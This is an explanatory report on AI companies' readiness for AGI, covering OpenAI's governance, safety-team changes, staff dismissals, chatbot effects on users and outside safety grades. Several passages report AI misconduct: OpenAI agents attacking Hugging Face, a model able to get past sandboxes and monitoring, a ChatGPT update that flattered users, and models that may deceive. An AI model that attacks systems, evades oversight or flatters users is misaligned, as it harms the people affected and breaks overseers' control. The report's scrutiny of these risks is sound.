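OpenAI's board has more authority than its executives but less information. In 2024 the company made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release. Its main weakness is that it depends on the people it oversees for this information.

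Firstpost reported in December 2023 that, under the first version of the framework, the Preparedness team would send monthly reports to the advisory group, which would make recommendations to both Altman and the board. In the 2025 version, the recommendations go to leadership, and the board committee can require reports. The committee might not learn that an executive has rejected a recommendation if it does not know to ask.

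OpenAI added checks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The formal process had previously centered on deployment, so the first review gives reviewers a chance to object earlier. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and does not specify which can proceed without the group.

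### Preparedness, safety and the chief futurist

The head of preparedness was for a time the executive most directly responsible for catastrophic risk at OpenAI. When the company advertised the post in December 2025, it said the new hire would lead the technical strategy behind the framework and carry it out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The head of preparedness worked within the safety organization and did not decide on releases. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026.

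He led the team for less than six months. In July Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left the company. OpenAI made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety and put her in charge of the safety organization, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, chief research officer Mark Chen argued that merging research and safety would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

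The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The accounts disagree over whether this is still a team. Scandinaro stayed to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

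Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI's own framework supports this concern, noting that a model good enough at hacking might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise its ability to manage every other risk. A cyber specialist might find a weakness in the monitoring without knowing that the biology specialist was relying on it. Jain could make that connection if she has the time and staff to look for it.

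The merger also put someone with authority over research in charge of safety. In August, Glaese used that authority to hold up work until it met OpenAI's tighter requirements for training runs. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" in the meantime. No adviser at OpenAI is known to have stopped this much work. The hold supports Chen's case for merging safety with research, though it came after a public disaster, when stopping was easier to justify. A harder test will be whether Glaese imposes a hold before anything has gone wrong, when a competitor is about to release a better model.

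The chief futurist had no comparable power, and the Preparedness Framework gives the post no part in release decisions. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, became chief futurist in early 2026 to study how AI would change the world. He, Heidecke and the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, had all left by August. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists their departures alongside those of several commercial executives.

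### The equivalents at other companies

Anthropic has come closer to giving one named person a veto. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer also handled reports of policy violations and had to tell the board about serious ones. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

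Kaplan's two jobs create a different conflict from Kwon's. He helps lead the research that produces more capable models, so he has a reason to judge them safe enough to continue with. But he also understands the models, and Amodei would find it hard to dismiss a co-founder's objection.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures and works with a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model has reached a dangerous threshold, a governance body must approve its safety case before general release. The published plans do not give Legg a personal veto.

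Meta's 2025 framework does not name a comparable officer. A leadership team reviews the assessment of a model's risks and can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

| Post or body | Reporting line and staff | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chief strategy officer, OpenAI (Kwon) | Oversees policy, legal affairs, risk and other departments; Ball's team reports to him | None in the framework, unless Altman designates him to decide |
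| Senior advisor for AGI readiness, OpenAI (Miles Brundage, until October 2024) | Advised executives and the board; led the AGI Readiness team | Advice only |
| Head of preparedness, OpenAI (Scandinaro, February to July 2026) | Worked within the safety organization; led the Preparedness team | Assessed dangers and proposed safeguards |
| Chief futurist, OpenAI (Achiam, 2026) | Took the post as his former team dissolved | Advice only |
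| Vice president of research and safety, OpenAI (Glaese, since July 2026) | Oversees the safety organization, including Jain | Has held up training work until it met requirements |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic (Kaplan, since October 2024) | Reported serious breaches to the board | Joint approval with Amodei, under the 2024 policy |
| AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind (Legg) | Works with a second council that reviews projects | Recommendations |
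| Leadership team, Meta | Draws on reviewers from research and product teams | Can approve a release or require more safeguards |

### Miles Brundage's verdict and departure

Brundage's job title was the one most directly about whether OpenAI was prepared for AGI. He joined as a policy researcher and later ran that research before becoming an advisor, according to his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced. He advised the executives and the board. When he left in October 2024, after six years, he judged that no frontier lab was ready.

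He gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of them. He wanted independence and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were.

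OpenAI offered to support Brundage's later work, and his farewell message urged colleagues who cared about the mission to see how much difference they could make at the company. He warned them against groupthink and told them that people usually overestimate the downside of raising concerns. He also thought culture mattered more at an AI company than elsewhere, because regulation left so many decisions to the company's staff.

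Brundage disagreed more openly with his chief executive, Altman, on policy. Altman had called for democracies to stay ahead of China in AI. Brundage thought that treating AI development as a race would lead companies to cut corners on safety and would raise the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. He wanted Western developers to find a way to show that their AI did not threaten other countries.

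The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that Brundage's friendly tone in his farewell may have been tactical. Harsh public criticism puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages safety-minded people from applying to work there. Someone who thought OpenAI's leaders could still be persuaded might therefore say less than he believed. The newsletter acknowledges that Brundage may instead have had few complaints, and the farewell doesn't show which explanation is right. His statement that he had already given his advice is also ambiguous. One commenter took it to mean that the executives had stopped listening, but he could have written the same thing if they had listened.

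He had seen OpenAI from the inside and had no obvious commercial reason to call it unprepared, so outsiders can give weight to his conclusion. He said the same of every other frontier lab, though he knew less about them. He did not publish a list of the gaps he had described to the board, so outsiders cannot check how many of them OpenAI has closed since.

Brundage later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*, is its executive director. The institute promotes independent audits of AI companies. As an employee he could tell OpenAI's board what was missing, but he needed the company's approval to publish much of it. An outside auditor could also report to the public, if the companies gave it access.

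### The teams OpenAI created and dissolved

OpenAI dissolved Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Five months earlier, it had dissolved its Superalignment team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that wider research efforts would absorb Superalignment's work.

| Team | Created | Dissolved | Purpose | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
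| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Learn within four years how to make superintelligence safe | Wider research at OpenAI; both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready | Economic research went to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Keep the company's work and culture in line with its mission | Staff joined other teams; Achiam became chief futurist, then left |
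| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | Assess catastrophic risks and design safeguards | Separate leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all under Jain |

Critics think OpenAI is losing its ability to prepare for AGI. Fortune reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August 2024. Meanwhile, the company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. Fortune had earlier reported that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The Obsolete Newsletter looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked at the company. That last figure is weak evidence, since people in the technology industry often change jobs within five years.

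A company can also lose work when it transfers projects between teams, even if it fires nobody. Brundage arranged for some of his team's projects to go to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI also dissolved less than two years later. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI for over three years, left the month after Brundage did. She wrote that with the AGI Readiness team gone, she could not see a place to continue this kind of work.

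OpenAI's defenders can argue that safety work belongs with the people who build the models, because even an excellent report from a separate team may arrive after the engineers have made their decisions. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required safety reviews earlier in a model's development, and it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The leads for each kind of catastrophic risk still have their jobs. On this view, OpenAI has moved safety work to where it has more effect, and the number of dissolved teams overstates the loss.

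Both readings are probably right, but about different kinds of work. Campbell's subjects included digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Every new model needs those tests, so some engineering team will want the people who run them. But releases don't depend on settling whether AI is sentient, or on answering Brundage's broad question of whether the company and the world will be ready in time. An engineer can make one model safer without addressing Brundage's question, and after October 2024 it was no longer the main job of any team at OpenAI.

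Ball's team took up part of that job in July 2026, 21 months later. Its subjects overlap with those of AGI Readiness, and it has influence with an executive who is more powerful than an advisor. But it must also propose laws on OpenAI's behalf, while Brundage's narrower task was to tell executives and the board what the company lacked. If Ball's team concludes that OpenAI is not ready, it will first tell the executive who oversees the company's policy and legal work.

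## Psychological preparation of staff and users

An employee who concludes that an AI company is not ready for AGI has to decide whether to say so. Current and former staff describe pressures to keep quiet and carry on, including groupthink, which Brundage warned his colleagues about, and shares that reward people for staying. Some also describe a sense that AGI will arrive whatever they do. Users need a different kind of preparation, because some of the hundreds of millions of people who talk to these systems every week come to depend on them.

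### Believing in AGI without acting on it

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he told the remaining staff to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work required. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

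Leike seems to have meant that believing in AGI had too little effect on what OpenAI's staff did. They hardly needed persuading that AGI was possible, since building it was the company's stated aim. But an engineer may expect AGI within five years and still spend the whole week on a product launch, because the launch has a deadline and a manager is asking about it.

Rosie Campbell gave similar advice six months later in her farewell message. She asked her colleagues to remember that the mission was not simply to "build AGI", and to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected this decade. She also urged them to try to say true things that were inconvenient or hard to face. The changes of the past year and the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture had unsettled her. Such departures can make groupthink worse,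 because the people most likely to object have left.

Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team with Leike, announced his departure the same week with a different message. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. An outsider who read only one of their statements would have misjudged how much the two men agreed.

### Shares and the sense of inevitability

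Jacob Coxon trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning on September 8, 2026. In posts quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

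This belief can be partly self-fulfilling. If the researchers at each of five companies expect the other four to continue, none of them sees much point in stopping, even if all would prefer to stop together. One resignation may change little, but that is no reason to reject a joint agreement, which would change what the other four companies do. Coxon also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

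International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". People who believe this might take more care, or they might skip a safety check because they think they have no time for it. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would, so his testimony about Anthropic is mainly a forecast. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes a recent statement by Anthropic that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

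Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any shares. His warning is more credible because he gave up money to make it, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Most staff have a strong reason to wait. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, an employee's 0.001% stake would be worth $15 million. Someone who leaves with that stake and then convinces the public that the company is dangerous may also reduce the value of their own shares.

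Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His reply is in one way better evidence than Coxon's posts, because he still works at the company he was describing. Hubinger works on reducing the risk, so he is acting on his belief. It is harder to explain why someone who shared his estimate would work on making the models more capable, unless they also believed that a less careful company would otherwise build such models first.

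### The staff letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, July 28, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

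The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy advocate who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

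People often keep a doubt to themselves because they think nobody else shares it, and a public list of names helps correct that. But Anthropic's staff needed little courage to sign a letter their chief executive had signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI also endorsed the idea. The request would not have cost any of the companies a sale. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about self-improving AI is common among staff, but weak evidence that they would accept a loss to prevent it.

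### Non-disparagement agreements and the dismissals of 2026

Former OpenAI employees have been freer to criticize the company since May 2024, when Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. It also said it would not cancel shares they had already earned. Later it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, and outside graders have counted the policy in OpenAI's favor.

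Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more that June in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies not to punish staff who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. Under OpenAI's change, former employees can criticize the company, but they may still break a confidentiality agreement if they publish internal documents as evidence.

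In the fall of 2026, OpenAI used its rules on confidential information to dismiss three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the dismissals on October 1 and said an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor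 what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he denied leaking intellectual property, and the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

OpenAI's research leaders rejected this account on October 9. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. They also said the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. They did not give details of the breach because they generally keep employment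 matters private.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can be right about a danger and also share a file he shouldn't have. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle the matter. Its remaining staff have to guess which conversations with METR could get them fired, so cautious employees will talk to METR less. A written rule on what staff may tell outside investigators would reduce their fear of being fired without protecting anyone who leaked trade secrets.

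Insider testimony is informative because insiders see how a company behaves when it is in a hurry, which published plans do not record. In late September 2026, David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. His complaint resembles Leike's from two years earlier, although the two men worked on different teams.

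But these critics chose to speak out, so we can't tell from them how common their opinions are. Readers also share alarming posts, and Coxon's drew more than 125 million views. To find out what most staff think, a researcher would need to survey randomly chosen employees and keep their answers from their employers.

### Trials of how chatbots affect users

Researchers have better ways to study users, because they can randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a large trial of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and conversation type (free conversation,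 daily prompts on personal topics or daily prompts on impersonal topics).

On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Discussing personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation.

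Participants who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. This does not prove that heavy use does harm, because the researchers chose the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk. Average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

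In a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for emotional content, and surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024. Most of the people they sampled used ChatGPT for practical or emotionally neutral purposes, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over all users can therefore hide problems in a small group.

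For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Stanford, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day, and a browser extension blocked the most popular services. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of this size would make a person at the median less lonely than about 54% of people.

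The difference was still there two weeks after the break ended. People in the two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI. Their emotional state and general well-being did not measurably improve. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dolan (2026) notes that the researchers had designed the trial to detect effects three times as large, that their main analysis departed from their registered plan, and that other scientists have not yet reviewed the work. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which could have influenced how they described their feelings. The result needs repeating, but it is a reason to study ordinary office use as well as companionship.

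Trials of chatbots as companions have had discouraging results but have not shown much harm. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did improve their mood at the time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial of 183 people that compared a companion chatbot with word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, and participants found the word games more habit-forming.

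A year-long study of more than 2,000 people found that those who talked to chatbots more felt slightly lonelier afterwards, and that lonelier people were slightly more likely to turn to chatbots. In Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, Dunigan Folk, one of the study's researchers, calls chatbots "social junk food" because they feel good for a moment but may not give the support that people do.

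### Turning a percentage into people

None of these trials was large enough to measure rare crises, but OpenAI has data on everyone who uses ChatGPT. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same estimate, 0.15%, for users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

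ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so a rate of 0.15% gives about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same calculation gives about 560,000 for psychosis or mania. Adding these estimates would count some people twice, because one person can show several of these signs.

The estimates could be badly wrong because rare cases are hard to count. If OpenAI's classifiers wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, that error alone would add about 800,000 people to the total. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change as it improved its methods, and outsiders cannot check them without access to private conversations.

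They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product this popular will reach many people who are already in danger. The company does control how its model responds. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. These cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But even if the model failed only 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week.

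### Lawsuits, and the safeguards that followed

Families began suing before OpenAI published these estimates. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle claims over harm to minors, according to a headline listed in ZDNet Korea's *외로우신가요...챗봇보다 낯선 이에게 문자하세요*.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over deaths. A complaint gives only one side's account, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused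 a suicide, but the companies changed their products without waiting for verdicts.

| Date | Warning or harm | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| March 2025 | Fang and colleagues link heavy use with loneliness and dependence | OpenAI helps run the study and publishes the results |
| April 2025 | An update makes ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
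| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI introduces parental controls in September |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of crisis | It releases a model improved with clinicians' advice |
| November 2025 | Families and users file seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI, which faces suits of its own, ends open-ended chats for under-18s |

OpenAI studied the psychological risks before these lawsuits but added most of the protections afterwards. Phones and televisions had offered parental controls for years, but OpenAI introduced them five months after Adam Raine's death and a month after his parents sued. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI also admitted that it had not been testing specifically for flattery before releases, and that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

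On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The protections were therefore weakest for some of ChatGPT's heaviest users, the group in which OpenAI's own researchers had found more signs of dependence.

OpenAI was also unprepared for how people would react to losing a model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Phang and colleagues had asked users about this kind of change nine months earlier. Both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. OpenAI could have announced the withdrawal date in advance.

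OpenAI also dropped its non-disparagement terms with staff only after the press exposed them. The companies deserve credit for responding, and OpenAI for publishing research that made it look worse. But a company preparing for AGI cannot rely on lawsuits and newspapers to find its mistakes, because a more capable system could do more damage before anyone reported it.

### Proposals for society at large

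In January 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how people and societies could cope with rapid change brought by AI, including which cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities people need and which coping strategies are worth teaching. Its study, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, contains more than 200 of their essays. The essays can suggest what to try, but they do not test whether it works.

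One contributor, the futurist Jerome Glenn (2026), argues that resilience depends on international regulation. He wants a global observatory to warn governments about progress toward AGI, a certification system for trustworthy AGI, a United Nations convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. These measures might reduce the shocks people have to absorb, but they would do little for someone who has already stopped seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company.

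Fang and colleagues' proposals address that problem more directly. They want lessons about AI to cover its psychological effects as well as the technology. They also suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to see other people. But in their trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. Someone who relies on a chatbot might also feel rejected if it suddenly became distant, so developers should test the idea on a small scale first.

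Based on the Canadian student trial, a cheaper option may be to pair people up and ask them to text each other every day. Students in those pairs were also the most likely to continue after the trial ended. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, cautions that students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion chatbot might be more valuable to isolated older adults.

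## How outside experts grade the companies

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on safety, and none earned better than a C+. The companies' grades were lowest for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds people, where the best was a D+. Two other studies also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above the other big developers. But one gave OpenAI 83% and the other gave it 33%, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the graders were looking for.

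### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

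The staff sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. The seven reviewers, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3.

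| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
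| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The table is probably right, because the Institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 required for a C+. One of the report's main findings is that no company scored above a C- in existential safety. This is true, but the highest grade was a D+, so the finding makes the results sound slightly better than they were.

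The top scores have barely moved in the past year. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and 2.67 in the December 2025 edition. OpenAI went from 2.10 to 2.31 and then to 2.28. Changes of a few hundredths aren't meaningful, because the Institute also changed some of the reviewers and indicators. But a flat score is not reassuring, because the standard for being ready rises as models improve.

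### The existential safety grades

The existential safety grade bears most directly on AGI because it measures how well a company is preparing to control systems as capable as people. It covers the company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its controls on models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The overall grade can hide a low grade for existential safety. Anthropic got a C+ overall, with a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety.

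The reviewers found that even the three top-rated companies had "no explicit safety strategy". They said these companies did better than the rest only because they had published more research and given outside researchers more help. That is harsh on Google DeepMind, whose 2025 technical plan describes two lines of defense in detail. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

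Another reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Researchers might find signs that a model intends to deceive its users without knowing how to remove that intention. Boaz Barak takes nearly the opposite view, that detecting bad behavior matters more than preventing it. Detection can prevent harm if someone acts on it, for example by keeping the model off the market. The objection therefore matters less if someone at the company has the authority to stop a release.

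A reviewer also doubted that alignment should be the main safety strategy. Some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because models were too agreeable or complied too readily with users' requests. A model that did exactly what each user wanted would still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

### What the reviewers found missing

Almost no company lets independent experts check its own safety tests. Several let outsiders test models before release, but these testers are not fully independent. Developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of them, and companies reveal little about whether testers may publish what they find.

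The reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they assessed. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign some people to use the model and others to use only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does at a potentially dangerous task. Without one, a company may know that its model answers difficult biology questions but not whether those answers would help a beginner make a weapon.

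Companies' own staff often use a model before outsiders have tested it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it said that some testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the reviewers received their evidence, which made this delay look more serious. OpenAI has since described a safety review before internal use, but the July grades do not reflect it.

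Most safety frameworks also lack quantitative thresholds. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker, it can decide what counts as meaningful after seeing the results. Outsiders could more easily check a numerical threshold. For example, a company could promise to strengthen safeguards if beginners with the model complete a dangerous task twice as often as beginners without it.

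The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's framework does not name a decision-maker. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can use it safely. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies offer several ways to report a concern, some anonymous, and cover breaches of the safety framework. They are much weaker on what happens after a report. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some later stages, which include standards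 for investigations and checks on whether the system works.

A company may also behave worse than its policy suggests. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an alleged dismissal at OpenAI. OpenAI received its C for governance before the October 2026 dispute over the three safety researchers it fired.

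The Future of Life Institute's earlier advice suggests that it is easier to get a company to publish a policy than to rebuild a team. In the summer of 2025, the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that Anthropic publish a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had done so by June 2026, though the Index may not have been the cause. The Index also recommended that OpenAI rebuild the safety teams it had lost, but OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team early in 2026. A company can publish a policy in a few weeks, while rebuilding a team takes much longer and costs more.

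### Scores against practice in other dangerous industries

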